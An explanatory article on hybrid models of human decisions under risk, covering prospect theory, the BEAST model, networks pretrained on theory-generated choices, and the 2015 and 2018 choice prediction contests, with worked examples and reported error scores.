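# Hybrid models of human decisions: combining cognitive theories with neural networks

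## Choice under risk, its known biases, and four ways to add a neural network

A hybrid decision model combines an explicit theory of how people choose with a flexible component, usually a neural network, that learns from recorded choices. The theories come from economics and psychology, and the best known, prospect theory, can be stated in half a page. A small theory like this has a few parameters, each of which a reader can interpret, but it misses regularities that appear in large collections of choices. A neural network can learn those regularities, but it needs a lot of data, and its thousands of weights can't be interpreted individually.

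Part of the interest in such models is practical. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) notes that good models of choice can help engineers build artificial agents that better fit human preferences. A program that advises a person or acts for her may have to infer what she wants from a record of what she buys, insures and bets on. This is hard because people's choices don't always serve their aims. A woman who buys a lottery ticket every Friday may love long shots or may misjudge her chances, and her purchases look the same either way. A model that includes the known biases might distinguish the two cases, provided that the added network leaves it readable enough to show which part explains her choices.

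### Gambles and what they are worth

Most of this research uses gambles because numbers can describe a gamble completely. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes x₁, x₂, … with their probabilities p₁, p₂, …. Its expected value, Σ pᵢxᵢ, is the average payoff over many plays. A 5% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5. Someone who cared only about average winnings would be indifferent between this gamble and a sure $5.

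Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in its modern form in 1944, replaces the money with its subjective value:

EU = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

Here u is the utility function, which converts an amount of money into its value to the person. If the curve of u flattens, so that the second $50 adds less value than the first, the person will turn down gambles that are fair on average. The formula uses the probabilities unchanged.

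Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 because people depart from this formula in systematic ways. The new formula looks similar:

V = Σ π(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

The value function v applies to gains and losses measured from a reference point, usually the person's present position, and it is steeper for losses. The function π turns each stated probability into a decision weight. It gives small probabilities more than their due and large ones less. In a revised version, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave both curves the specific shapes that researchers still use:

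v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The exponents α and β set how fast sensitivity fades as amounts grow, and λ sets how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. The exponent γ sets how strongly the weighting curve bends for gains, and δ does the same for losses. At γ = 1 the curve for gains is a straight line, so the weights equal the probabilities.

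The 1992 version also weights probabilities cumulatively. The weight of a gain is w applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the chance of doing better. In a die game that pays $2, $4 or $6 on the even numbers, the $4 prize gets a weight of w(1/3) − w(1/6). Cumulative weighting fixed a flaw in the 1979 formula, which could predict that a person would prefer a gamble that was worse in every respect. The two versions agree for gambles with a single prize.

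To measure the curves, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer displayed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, narrower set of amounts then located the point where the student switched, which is the gamble's cash equivalent. The researchers fitted the curves to each student separately. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the weighting exponents were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. They warned that fitting a fixed formula tests the theory and the chosen shape of its curves together, and they put more trust in the qualitative pattern. Of the 25 students, 22 avoided risk for likely gains and sought it for likely losses, and did the reverse when the probabilities were small.

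With these numbers, a 5% chance of $100 is worth roughly as much to this person as a sure $10, twice the gamble's $5 average. The utility of $100 is 100^0.88, about 57.5, and the weighting curve with γ = 0.61 turns 5% into a weight of about 0.13. The gamble's value is therefore 0.13 × 57.5, about 7.6, compared with a utility of 5^0.88, about 4.1, for a sure $5. This person should take the gamble over $5, and should even pay $9 for it.

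The utility function makes the gamble less attractive, while the probability weighting makes it more attractive. Without the weighting, the gamble's value falls to 0.05 × 57.5, about 2.9, which is equivalent to a sure $3.30, and the person would take the $5. She prefers the gamble only because of the weight she gives the small probability. The fitted curves are only an approximation, since the median student in the 1992 experiment put the cash equivalent of this gamble at $14.

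### From values to choices

People do not give the same answer each time. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of their gambles in a later session, the correlation between a student's first and second cash equivalents averaged only 0.55. A model of choice therefore predicts a probability, and for two options the usual way to get one is the logistic choice rule:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η(V_gamble − V_sure)))

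The parameter η controls how noisy choices are. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the degree of determinism in people's responses. In the example, the gamble's value exceeds that of the sure $5 by about 3.5 units. At η = 0 the person chooses at random, regardless of the values. At 0.1 she takes the gamble 59% of the time, at 0.5 about 85%, and at 1 about 97%. A choice rate near one half can therefore mean either that she values the options almost equally or that she chooses carelessly, and a single problem cannot distinguish the two. The size of η also depends on the units of the utility function, so two people's η values are comparable only if both people have the same utility function.

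Most studies score a model by its mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared gap between the predicted and observed choice rates for each problem, averaged over all problems. The values are small, so it helps to multiply them by 100. On that scale an MSE of 1 corresponds to a typical miss of ten percentage points.

### BEAST

Prospect theory is known to have trouble with new data. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2017) lists 14 documented departures from maximizing expected value and points out that different models, with different assumptions, explain different subsets of them. One of its problems has the same form as the $100 example, at a fifth of the stakes. In it, 125 students in Israel chose between 1 shekel for sure and a 5% chance of 20 shekels. With the 1992 median parameters, the gamble is worth about 2 shekels under prospect theory, which therefore predicts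 that most students would take it. They took it 39% of the time in the first five rounds, before they saw any results, and 29% of the time in the last five of 25 rounds, when they saw the outcomes after each choice.

It is not entirely clear why these students differ from the 1992 ones. Erev and colleagues suspected that repeated choice caused the difference, but a control in which 60 people faced each problem once showed no stronger liking for the long shot. They also suggest that the extra weight on rare events grows as the events get rarer, since their students took comparable gambles at 1% odds about half the time. Real payment and small stakes could matter too. A bias measured in one laboratory need not carry over to the next, which is a problem for a program that has to infer what somebody wants.

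Their alternative is BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. It has no utility function and no weighting curve. Under BEAST a person prefers option A to option B when

[EV_A − EV_B] + [ST_A − ST_B] + e > 0

The first bracket is the difference in expected value. The second is the difference between the averages of a few imagined outcomes for each option (at most three in the fitted model). The term e is random noise from a normal distribution. To imagine an outcome, the person uses one of four sampling tools, each representing a behavioral tendency. They work as follows on the choice between the 5% chance of $100 and the sure $5.

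- The unbiased tool draws an outcome at the stated odds. The gamble yields nothing in 19 draws out of 20, so the sure $5 usually looks better. This tool stands for the wish to avoid immediate regret.
- The uniform tool treats all outcomes as equally likely, so the $100 comes up in half the draws.
- The pessimistic tool compares the worst outcomes, $0 and $5. It works this way only when some gain is possible and the two worst outcomes are far enough apart, as they are here.
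- The sign tool draws at the stated odds but counts every gain as equally large. The sure $5 is a gain every time, the gamble one time in 20.

The two options have the same expected value, so the model's choice depends on the tools and the noise. Only the uniform tool often favors the gamble. With the published parameters, fewer than one in seven imagined draws favor the gamble before any feedback, so most simulated people take the $5. With feedback, the model relies less on the biased tools and more on the unbiased one, so even fewer simulated people choose the gamble, in line with the drop from 39% to 29%. That agreement is weak evidence on its own, because Erev and colleagues tuned BEAST on a set of 90 problems that included this one. Better evidence comes from two prediction contests, where BEAST did well on problems its builders had not yet seen.

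BEAST's developers concede that the model is inelegant and that they chose some of its details after the fact to fit the data. It also has no closed formula for choice rates, so *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), which uses BEAST as a benchmark, simulates 1,500 artificial people through 25 rounds of every problem and averages their choices.

### Why a plain network fails on small data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Here its input is the numbers that describe a pair of gambles, and its output is the predicted share of people who will choose the first gamble. In between are layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. Training means repeatedly adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce the error on problems with known choice rates. A network with enough weights can memorize its training problems,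 including chance variation in the data, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore judge the network by its error on problems held out of training. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, likewise describe the goal as finding a function from choice problems to decisions that does well on problems outside the training set. They add that prospect theory, unlike such a function, explains why people favor one gamble over another.

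Choice experiments produce very little data for training a network. According to Peterson and colleagues, influential papers used a few dozen choice problems, and the largest data set before their own had fewer than 300. Erev and colleagues tuned BEAST on 90 problems, which yield 450 choice rates, one per problem for each block of five rounds, but the best dense network that Bourgin and colleagues found for data of this kind has around 100,000 weights. The choice rates are also noisy. If 30 people each choose once and the true rate is 50%, the observed rate can easily fall anywhere from 32% to 68%.

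A plain network also has no built-in reason to rate a 5% chance of $100 above a 5% chance of $90, or to treat one input as a probability and another as a sum of money. It has to learn all of this from the same few hundred numbers, whereas prospect theory has it in the formula. In Bourgin and colleagues' comparison for the 2015 prediction contest, a plain network working from the raw descriptions of the gambles had an MSE of 7.39 on the scale above, a typical miss of about 27 points, while BEAST had an MSE of 0.99.

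### Where the theory goes

One remedy is to collect more data, which is expensive. The other is to build the theory into the network, and researchers have done this in four ways.

| The theory supplies | How the model works | What a reader can still inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | A network trains on choices that the theory generates, then on human ones | Very little, since the theory ends up spread over the weights |
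| Input features | A learning algorithm receives the theory's forecast, or its ingredients, as extra inputs | The inputs, though not easily the use the algorithm makes of them |
| The architecture | The network's layers follow the theory's formula, and only the curves are learned | The learned utility and weighting curves, as plots |
| One term of a sum | A neural residual adds whatever the theory leaves unexplained | The theory's parameters, if the residual has not taken over their work |

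Bourgin and colleagues developed the training-data design. They generated about 100,000 new gamble problems, had BEAST predict a choice rate for each, and trained a network until it imitated BEAST closely. They call the resulting weights a cognitive model prior. They then fine-tuned the network, training it further on the small set of real human choices with a learning rate so low (one millionth) that the human data correct the imitation without erasing it. The finished network needs only the raw description of a gamble as input. Bourgin and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up some of the theory's interpretability in exchange for easier integration and better prediction.

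The input-feature design is older. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016), in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*, computed quantities that are psychologically important according to BEAST and used them as inputs to a standard classification algorithm. Another variant uses the theory's own prediction as an input. In the $100 example, the row of numbers describing the problem would gain a column with the choice rate that BEAST predicts, and the algorithm would learn when to rely on it. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report that all seven hybrid entries in their contest used such a prediction from BEAST or a closely related model. The design also works for gambles described in ordinary prose. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), a language model extracts BEAST-style features from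 the text and a regression model makes the predictions.

Peterson and colleagues build the theory into the network's architecture and call the result a differentiable decision theory. Their network for expected utility has one output unit per gamble. The units in the layer before it hold the utilities of the outcomes, and the connections between the two layers carry the stated probabilities, so the network must compute Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). The network learns the shape of u, which a researcher can plot after training and compare with x^0.88. Adding a second small network for the probabilities gives a learned version of prospect theory. Researchers can also remove constraints one at a time to measure how much each assumption reduces predictive accuracy.

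A neural residual keeps the theory whole and adds a network beside it:

V(gamble) = V_theory(gamble) + N(gamble)

Economists often work this way with structural choice models, in which explicit parameters such as price sensitivity drive the choices. In the 1992 data, prospect theory with the median parameters values the 5% chance of $100 at $10, while the median student valued it at $14. A residual could learn the missing $4, but raising the exponent α of the utility function from 0.88 to about 1.03 would also close the gap. The two versions fit this gamble equally well with different values of α, which makes α hard to interpret. The student's sensitivity to money fades as the amounts grow if α is 0.88, but not if it is 1.03.

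A network can also output a theory's parameters instead of a choice. It takes a person's record of choices, or a description of the situation, and returns values for α, λ, γ and η, which the theory then uses to make predictions. Training such a network in advance on simulated people with known parameters is called amortized inference. As in an ordinary fit, the predictions come from a formula with four interpretable parameters, but the network's estimates of those parameters may be wrong.

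### Preference and error

All of these designs can predict choices without identifying which ones were mistakes. A preference is something a person would stand by, and an error is something she would want to take back once she saw it clearly. If one diner orders the fish because she likes it and another orders it because she misread the menu, their recorded choices are the same.

Somebody who pays $9 for a 5% chance of $100 may enjoy the prospect of winning and think the money well spent. Or she may feel that the odds are something like one in eight, roughly a weight of 0.13, and be annoyed to learn the real odds. The price also fits more than one pair of curves. A person with bent probability weights and a flattening utility curve values this gamble at about $10, but so does a person who takes probabilities at face value and has the utility function x^1.30, so that each further dollar is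 worth more to her than the last. More choices can separate these two people. The first would trade a 50% chance of $100 for about $37, and the second for about $59. The median student in 1992 valued it at $36, so there is good reason to think that most people in that experiment had bent weights and a flattening utility curve.

That does not show that the bent weights were errors. A decision weight of 0.13 might be a misjudgment of the odds, or it might express how much a person cares about having some chance rather than none. Theories also disagree about whether the same behavior reflects a preference or a bias. In the experiment of Erev and colleagues, people refused an even chance of winning or losing 50 shekels two thirds of the time. Prospect theory attributes this refusal to the value function, through λ, so it can be read as part of what the person wants. BEAST counts money at face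 value and attributes the refusal to a pessimistic habit, which Erev and colleagues regard as useful against an adversary and misleading elsewhere. A program that advised people using prospect theory would shield them from losses, while one that used BEAST might advise them to take some of these bets, at least when the odds were slightly in their favor. Economists and psychologists disagree about which program would serve people's interests.

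## Prediction contests: networks pretrained on choices generated by a theory

The Choice Prediction Competitions of 2015 and 2018 were public contests to predict people's choices between gambles. The organizers published the choice rates for one set of problems, asked entrants to predict the rates for another set, and scored the predictions by mean squared error (MSE). Bourgin and colleagues used the data from both contests to test whether a neural network predicts better when it is first trained on choices generated by a cognitive theory.

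The contests kept the 25-round format of Erev and colleagues, with five blocks of five choices. Some problems did not state the probabilities. A model takes 12 numbers that describe the gambles and the block, and predicts the share of people who choose gamble A.

### From BEAST to a pretrained network

Bourgin and colleagues generated the synthetic gambles for the cognitive model prior using published procedures for creating random problems like those in the contests. Their synth15 dataset has about 100,000 problems in the 2015 format, and synth18 has about 85,000 in the 2018 format. In the 2015 format, gamble A has at most two outcomes, while in the 2018 format either gamble can have more. They removed duplicates, problems that overlapped with the contests' own, and degenerate pairs such as two identical gambles.

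The original version of BEAST generated the labels for synth15, and a revised version that came out before the second contest generated those for synth18. Producing these labels takes only computing time, whereas measuring a human choice rate requires paying a group of participants.

They searched about 20,000 configurations for the network that learns to imitate these labels and chose three layers of 200, 275 and 100 units. During training, they pruned weak connections and added random new ones.

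A network that copied BEAST perfectly would predict only as well as BEAST, so any gain has to come from the last step, fine-tuning on the human choice rates from the contest. For this step, Bourgin and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, from 0.001 to 0.000001. The lower rate guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new.

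### Why a small learning rate acts as a prior

A single weight is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose pretraining left the weight at w₀, the human data fit best at w\*, and the error rises as ½h(w − w\*)² on either side of w\*. The number h measures how strongly the human data bear on this weight. Each training step moves the weight down the slope of the error by the learning rate η times the slope. After k steps the weight is at

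w_k = w\* + (1 − ηh)^k (w₀ − w\*)

The factor (1 − ηh)^k is the share of the distance from w₀ to w\* that the weight still has to cover after k steps. Suppose, for illustration, that h = 100 and k = 1,000. At a learning rate of η = 0.001, essentially none of the distance remains, so the starting point no longer matters. At η = 0.000001, about 90% remains. If the data constrain a weight a hundred times more strongly, so that h = 10,000, it covers almost the whole distance even at the lower rate. Fine-tuning at a low rate therefore changes the copy of BEAST where the human evidence is strong and leaves it mostly unchanged elsewhere.

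A Bayesian who took w₀ as her best guess before seeing any human data would reach a similar compromise. She would minimize

½h(w − w\*)² + ½λ(w − w₀)²

where λ expresses her confidence in w₀. Her solution leaves a share λ/(h + λ) of the distance uncovered. As long as the weight has moved only a little, the two shares nearly agree when λ = 1/(ηk), so dividing the learning rate by ten has about the same effect as ten times as much confidence in the theory. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, give the exact version for linear regression. There, k steps of gradient descent produce the same estimate as a normal prior centered on the starting weights, with a spread that depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the structure of the data. For nonlinear networks they claim only that some implicit prior of this sort exists.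 The 2019 network is nonlinear, and its optimizer also rescales every step, so the formula for one weight is a guide to what happens there and no more.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects to this use of the word "prior" in a similar case, where other researchers had pretrained a network on artificial languages drawn from a Bayesian model and then trained it briefly on each new language. Well and colleagues point out that the brief training minimizes only the error on the new data, and that objective includes no prior. When they extended this training from at most 15 passes through the data to 55, the training error kept falling while the error on unseen strings rose, most clearly in the languages where the test strings overlapped least with the training strings.

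Their experiments concern language, but the objection also applies to gambles, because the factor (1 − ηh)^k goes to zero as k grows. Only more data can weaken a Bayesian prior, but more passes over the same data also weaken the pull of the pretrained weights, so its strength depends on when the researcher stops training. A Bayesian prior is also a distribution over hypotheses, while the pretrained weights are a single point, a copy of BEAST with one set of fitted parameters. They don't record which of BEAST's predictions rest on solid evidence and which are guesses.

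Bourgin and colleagues themselves suggest two changes that would put the prior into the objective, though they did not test either. One adds a penalty λ‖w − w₀‖² on the distance from the pretrained weights, as in the Bayesian formula above. The other is an auxiliary loss, which keeps BEAST's labels in play during fine-tuning:

error on human choices + μ × error on BEAST's choices

Here μ sets how much the theory counts. The influence of both the auxiliary loss and the weight penalty would last through longer training. The auxiliary loss seems closer to what people usually mean by trusting a theory, because it acts on predictions directly. The penalty acts on weights, and a small change in weights can produce a large change in some predictions.

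### Scores on the contest problems

The table gives the errors Bourgin and colleagues report on the contests' test problems, as MSE × 100. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and an ensemble averages those of several different models.

| Model | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network on the raw descriptions | 7.39 | not reported |
| BEAST, in that year's version | 0.99 | 0.70 |
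| Random forest with features taken from BEAST | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Contest winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Ensemble with BEAST's forecast among its inputs | 0.70 | not reported |
| Network pretrained on BEAST, then fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.48 |

In the 2015 column, the pretrained and plain networks receive the same 12 numbers, but the pretrained network's error is fourteen times smaller. Most of that difference comes from pretraining on BEAST. A network that closely copied BEAST would have an error near 0.99 before training on any human choices, so fine-tuning accounts for the drop from 0.99 to 0.53. BEAST's predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points, and the fine-tuned network's by about 7. The 2015 winner was a small modification of BEAST that used no machine learning.

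For 2018, the paper reports an improvement of "0.0022 (16%) over the competition's theoretical baseline", but the two figures don't match. The 0.0022 is the improvement over BEAST, which is 31%. The 16% matches the improvement over the contest winner, a decision-tree model that Bourgin and colleagues had entered and that used BEAST's forecast as an input.

The pretrained networks were not contest entries, which makes their lead less trustworthy. Bourgin and colleagues built the 2018 one after they had already won the contest, and by then the 2015 test problems had been public for years. They warn that researchers tend to end up tuning their models on published test sets. The test sets are also small. Bourgin and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 210 problems, the size of the 2018 training set, from a much larger collection and scored BEAST on each. Its error varied widely and became stable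 only in samples of several thousand problems. Such variation could erase the pretrained network's lead of 0.09 over the 2018 winner, though not the gap between BEAST and the plain network.

### How the advantage shrinks with data

The larger collection is choices13k, which Bourgin and colleagues gathered on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It has 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 problems, more than ten times as many problems as the 2018 contest, with about 16 people per problem. Each participant completed 20 problems and received $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of the winnings from one of them. To save trials, the researchers used two blocks per problem instead of the contests' five.

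They set aside 20% of the problems in this dataset for testing and trained two networks of the same design on increasing shares of the human data for the rest. One network started from random weights and the other from the synth15 weights. They repeated this for ten random splits.

| Share of the training problems | Approximate number | Reduction in MSE × 100 from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.3 (from 3.9 to 1.6) |
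| 4% | 420 | 0.6 (from 2.0 to 1.4) |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.002 (from 0.947 to 0.945) |

Pretraining on choices generated by BEAST cuts the network's error by more than half when there are about 100 training problems, the size of a large laboratory study. With 420 problems, it brings the network's error just below the 1.41 of a random forest trained on the full set. With 10,400 problems, it makes almost no difference to accuracy. The scheme that prunes and regrows connections, which has nothing to do with psychology, lowers the plain network's error from 1.03 to 0.91 on the full data, about sixty times the reduction from BEAST. The pretrained network still needs fewer passes through the data to reach its final error, which Bourgin and colleagues found useful when they had thousands of configurations to try.

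The choices13k problems come from synth15, so the pretraining data already contained them with BEAST's labels. This leaked no human answers, but it may make the prior look slightly better in the top rows of the table than it would on entirely new gambles. In the bottom rows, the two networks may have similar errors partly because neither error can fall much further. A choice rate averaged over 16 people includes a good deal of chance, which no model can predict.

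Theory can still improve predictions when data are plentiful. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the journal version of Plonsky and colleagues' contest paper, reports that BEAST-GB, a hybrid that uses quantities from BEAST as inputs, predicts more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. The table shows a decline only in the value of BEAST as a starting point, which is bound to matter less after fine-tuning on enough data.

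### What a reader can recover from the weights

BEAST has interpretable parameters, such as the number of outcomes a person imagines or the influence of the biased tools, but none of them are inputs to the network. The network is trained only on gamble descriptions and choice rates, and many settings of its weights reproduce those rates equally well. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes no predictions. No single weight corresponds to pessimism or to the habit of treating all outcomes as equally likely, because each of these tendencies affects the choice rate through thousands of weights that also have other effects.

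Fine-tuning makes the problem worse. Before fine-tuning, the network approximates a version of BEAST with known parameters, so a researcher can run BEAST to find out how much the pessimistic tool contributes to a prediction. Afterwards, no setting of BEAST's parameters matches the network, so quantities such as the pessimistic tool's share have no correct value. A researcher could refit BEAST to the network's predictions, but the closest version of BEAST would leave out the corrections learned in fine-tuning, which are the reason for using the network.

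She can still compare the network's forecasts with BEAST's, problem by problem, to see where the theory goes wrong. Bourgin and colleagues hope for this kind of use when they write that accurate models may point theorists to regularities nobody has yet noticed. But for any one gamble, the comparison gives only a single number. If the network predicts that ten percentage points more people will take a long shot than BEAST does, that difference doesn't show whether the extra people enjoy long shots or misjudge the odds. Bourgin and colleagues concede a loss of interpretability, and for a program that has to separate wants from errors, that loss is nearly complete.

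### How much theory does the pretraining need?

Bourgin and colleagues left open how elaborate the theory has to be, including whether expected utility or prospect theory would be good enough to generate the synthetic choices. Later research on language models is relevant to this question in two ways.

In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky tested whether training on BEAST's labels improves the predictions of GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. Their 1,000 choice tasks describe gambles in words, without numbers. For example, an option paying 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise was described as an alternative for risk-takers after a bigger win, and the sure payment of 1 beside it as a consistent option without big surprises. About 31 people made each choice. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 900 of the tasks, had an MSE of 1.21 on the remaining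 100. Adding 20,000 numerical gambles with BEAST's labels to the training data gave an error of 1.23. Adding 935 numerical gambles from choices13k with real people's choices instead reduced the error to 1.10.

With 100 test tasks, the difference between 1.21 and 1.23 is not meaningful, and even 1.10 is not clearly better. Still, the 20,000 synthetic choices had no visible benefit, which is not surprising. BEAST predicts choice rates from stated payoffs and probabilities, and these descriptions include neither. GPT-4o also starts from a huge body of human writing instead of random weights, so it has less to gain from a theory than the small network of 2019 had. Models in this field now usually start from text. Centaur, for example, is a language model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10.7 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models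 of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), the size of such a model does not limit its accuracy on experiments like those in its training data.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, pretrained a small language model of about 10 million parameters on arithmetic instead of choices generated by a psychological theory. The training data were a million equations of the kind needed to compute an expected value, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In one version of the data, all numbers were equally likely. In the other, which they call ecological, the numbers followed frequencies found in everyday life, with many probabilities close to 0 or 1 and many small amounts of money. They then froze the model, fed it the expected-value calculation for each gamble in choices13k, and used the activations of its last layer as inputs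 to a regression that predicts people's choices, the only step that uses human data.

The ecological version accounts for 70.8% of the variance in choice rates on the choices13k problems without feedback, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory. However, its regression has 960 inputs, while prospect theory has a handful of parameters. On held-out problems the ecological version accounts for 57.7%, still six points above prospect theory's fit to the data it was tuned on. A plain network trained directly on the human choices reaches 62.3% on held-out problems. Much of the ecological version's performance depends on correct arithmetic. When Zhu and colleagues randomized the signs of the answers in the equations, the held-out figure fell to 38.5%. Pretraining on ten thousand equations worked as well as pretraining on a million.

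So a network can predict human choices fairly well after pretraining on a task that contains no biases, which suggests that much of what a network learns from BEAST is expected-value arithmetic. The evidence is indirect, because Zhu and colleagues did not also pretrain a network on BEAST, and they fit a regression on frozen activations instead of fine-tuning. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a related approach, with synthetic tasks that come from a language model's knowledge of the world. The language model names a pair of quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and generates plausible values for them. The researchers then train new models from scratch on these tasks.

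Zhu and colleagues also looked for prospect theory's curves inside their model. They fed it probabilities from 0 to 1 and amounts from −300 to 300, and reduced the activations for each number to a single coordinate. In the ecological version, these coordinates form curves similar to prospect theory's. The probability curve fits γ = 0.58, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains. The utility curve agrees less well, with an exponent of 0.42 for gains and a loss aversion λ of 1.4, compared with their 1992 medians of 0.88 and 2.25. Zhu and colleagues infer that if the curves come from learning arithmetic on a skewed distribution of numbers, people's departures from expected value may be mostly errors of computation rather than preferences.

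That is a large claim to base on the geometry of one model's activations. The version trained on equally likely numbers has curves that are less human-like, but it predicts held-out choices almost as well, 56.4% against 57.7%. The bent curves therefore can't be the main reason these models predict people's choices, so they are weak evidence about why people choose as they do.

Unlike a network's weights, a language model's written reasons can be read, but they may not match the choices it learned to predict. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, to predict choice rates and write out its reasoning. As a control, the paper replaced the human choices with synthetic ones from a model that always maximizes expected value, then counted the psychological mechanisms mentioned in the written reasoning.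 Expected value came first and risk aversion second, with loss aversion and the overweighting of small probabilities further down the list. The synthetic choices contained no loss aversion, though some of these mentions may be biases that the text considers and rejects.

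## Prediction contests: a theory's forecasts used as inputs

Pretraining uses a theory once, and enough human data can then erase its influence. With the input-feature design, the learning algorithm instead receives BEAST's forecast for every new gamble. It also receives hand-made features based on known tendencies in choice, such as the difference between the options' worst outcomes. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, the 2019 account of the second Choice Prediction Competition, calls these features insights and the theory's forecast a foresight.

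An algorithm might not need both the insights and BEAST's forecast, because BEAST computes its forecast from the tendencies those insights describe. Given the insights and some data, the algorithm could learn its own way to combine them, perhaps a better one. The contest paper cites a 1972 experiment by Einhorn that supports this possibility. Pathologists looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated the features they thought important, and predicted how long each patient would survive. A statistical formula that used only their ratings beat their predictions, and adding the predictions to the formula did not always improve it.

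### Psychological Forest

Plonsky, Erev and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Forest*, broke BEAST into six mechanisms and wrote 13 inputs to represent them. The table gives one input per mechanism for the choice between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. Each input is calculated as the gamble minus the sure amount.

| Mechanism | Input | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Difference in expected value | 0 |
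| Avoiding immediate regret | Chance that the gamble pays more, minus chance that it pays less | −0.90 |
| Treating outcomes as equally likely | Difference in averages if every outcome had the same odds | +45 |
| Seeking any gain | Difference in the chance of winning something | −0.95 |
| Pessimism | Difference between the worst outcomes | −5 |
| Dominance | Whether one option is at least as good in every respect | 0 |

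Some inputs have a second version for choices made after feedback, and some need an estimate when the odds aren't given. If the chance of the $100 were unknown, the forest's inputs would use an estimated value for the gamble, the average of its worst outcome ($0), its mean with equal odds ($50) and the value of the other option ($5). That is about $18, or $13 more than the sure $5. After feedback, the input becomes the average of this estimated difference and the true difference.

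Plonsky, Erev and colleagues also included four quantities that most modelers would try even without psychological theory: the differences in expected value, standard deviation, smallest outcome and largest outcome. They trained several standard algorithms on the 90 training problems of the 2015 contest and scored them on the 60 test problems. Predicting 50% for every problem gives an error (MSE × 100) of 7.62, and the plain network did little better at 7.39. A random forest with the raw description and the four simple quantities reached 1.42. Adding the 13 psychological inputs reduced its error to 0.87, and then adding BEAST's forecast reduced it to 0.70. Only this last model beat BEAST itself, which scored 0.99, by a statistically significant margin.

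Most of the improvement over guessing therefore comes from arithmetic that involves no bias, and the psychology removes about half of the remaining error. The learning algorithm matters too, since no neural network given all the insights had an error below 2.28. Insights also fell short in the contest itself when used without a forecast. The entry by Noti and colleagues, which used BEAST-style features but no forecast, had an error of 1.24 and finished 14th of 25, behind 13 variants of BEAST.

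Removing inputs also tests the theory. When Plonsky, Erev and colleagues trained the forest on the psychological inputs alone, its error was 0.98. Removing the expected-value inputs raised the error to 1.68, and removing the regret inputs raised it to 1.55. Removing any one of the next three mechanisms raised it only to between 1.04 and 1.11, and removing dominance lowered it to 0.94. The researchers conclude that people respond mainly to expected value and to the chance of getting the better payoff. The small increases are weaker evidence against the other mechanisms, because the inputs overlap. For the $100 gamble, the regret, gain-seeking and pessimism inputs all favor the sure $5, so a forest that loses one of them can use the others.

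### The 2018 contest

For the second contest, the organizers published 210 training problems and the code of two baseline models, a revised BEAST and Psychological Forest. Entrants had to submit working code by July 24, 2018, a day before the organizers released the 60 test problems, so nobody could tune a model to those problems. Forty-six teams registered, and they submitted 20 models in time. All but one of the models used behavioral theory in some way.

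Bourgin and colleagues won with a model now called BEAST-GB. It has the same inputs as Psychological Forest but replaces the random forest with boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts gambles into groups by asking yes-or-no questions about the inputs, then predicts each group's average choice rate. Boosting builds small trees one at a time, fits each to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds only a fraction of its correction to the prediction. The winning model had 978 trees, each at most three questions deep, and added about 1% of each tree's correction.

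The organizers converted each model's error into an equivalent number of observations (ENO), a measure from Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*. It compares the model with the obvious alternative, which is to watch some people face the problem and predict that the next person will do what they did on average. Let S² be the variance between people, and let d be the model's miss from the true average choice rate. The expected squared errors in predicting a new person are then

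model: S² + d²

average of m other people: S² + S²/m

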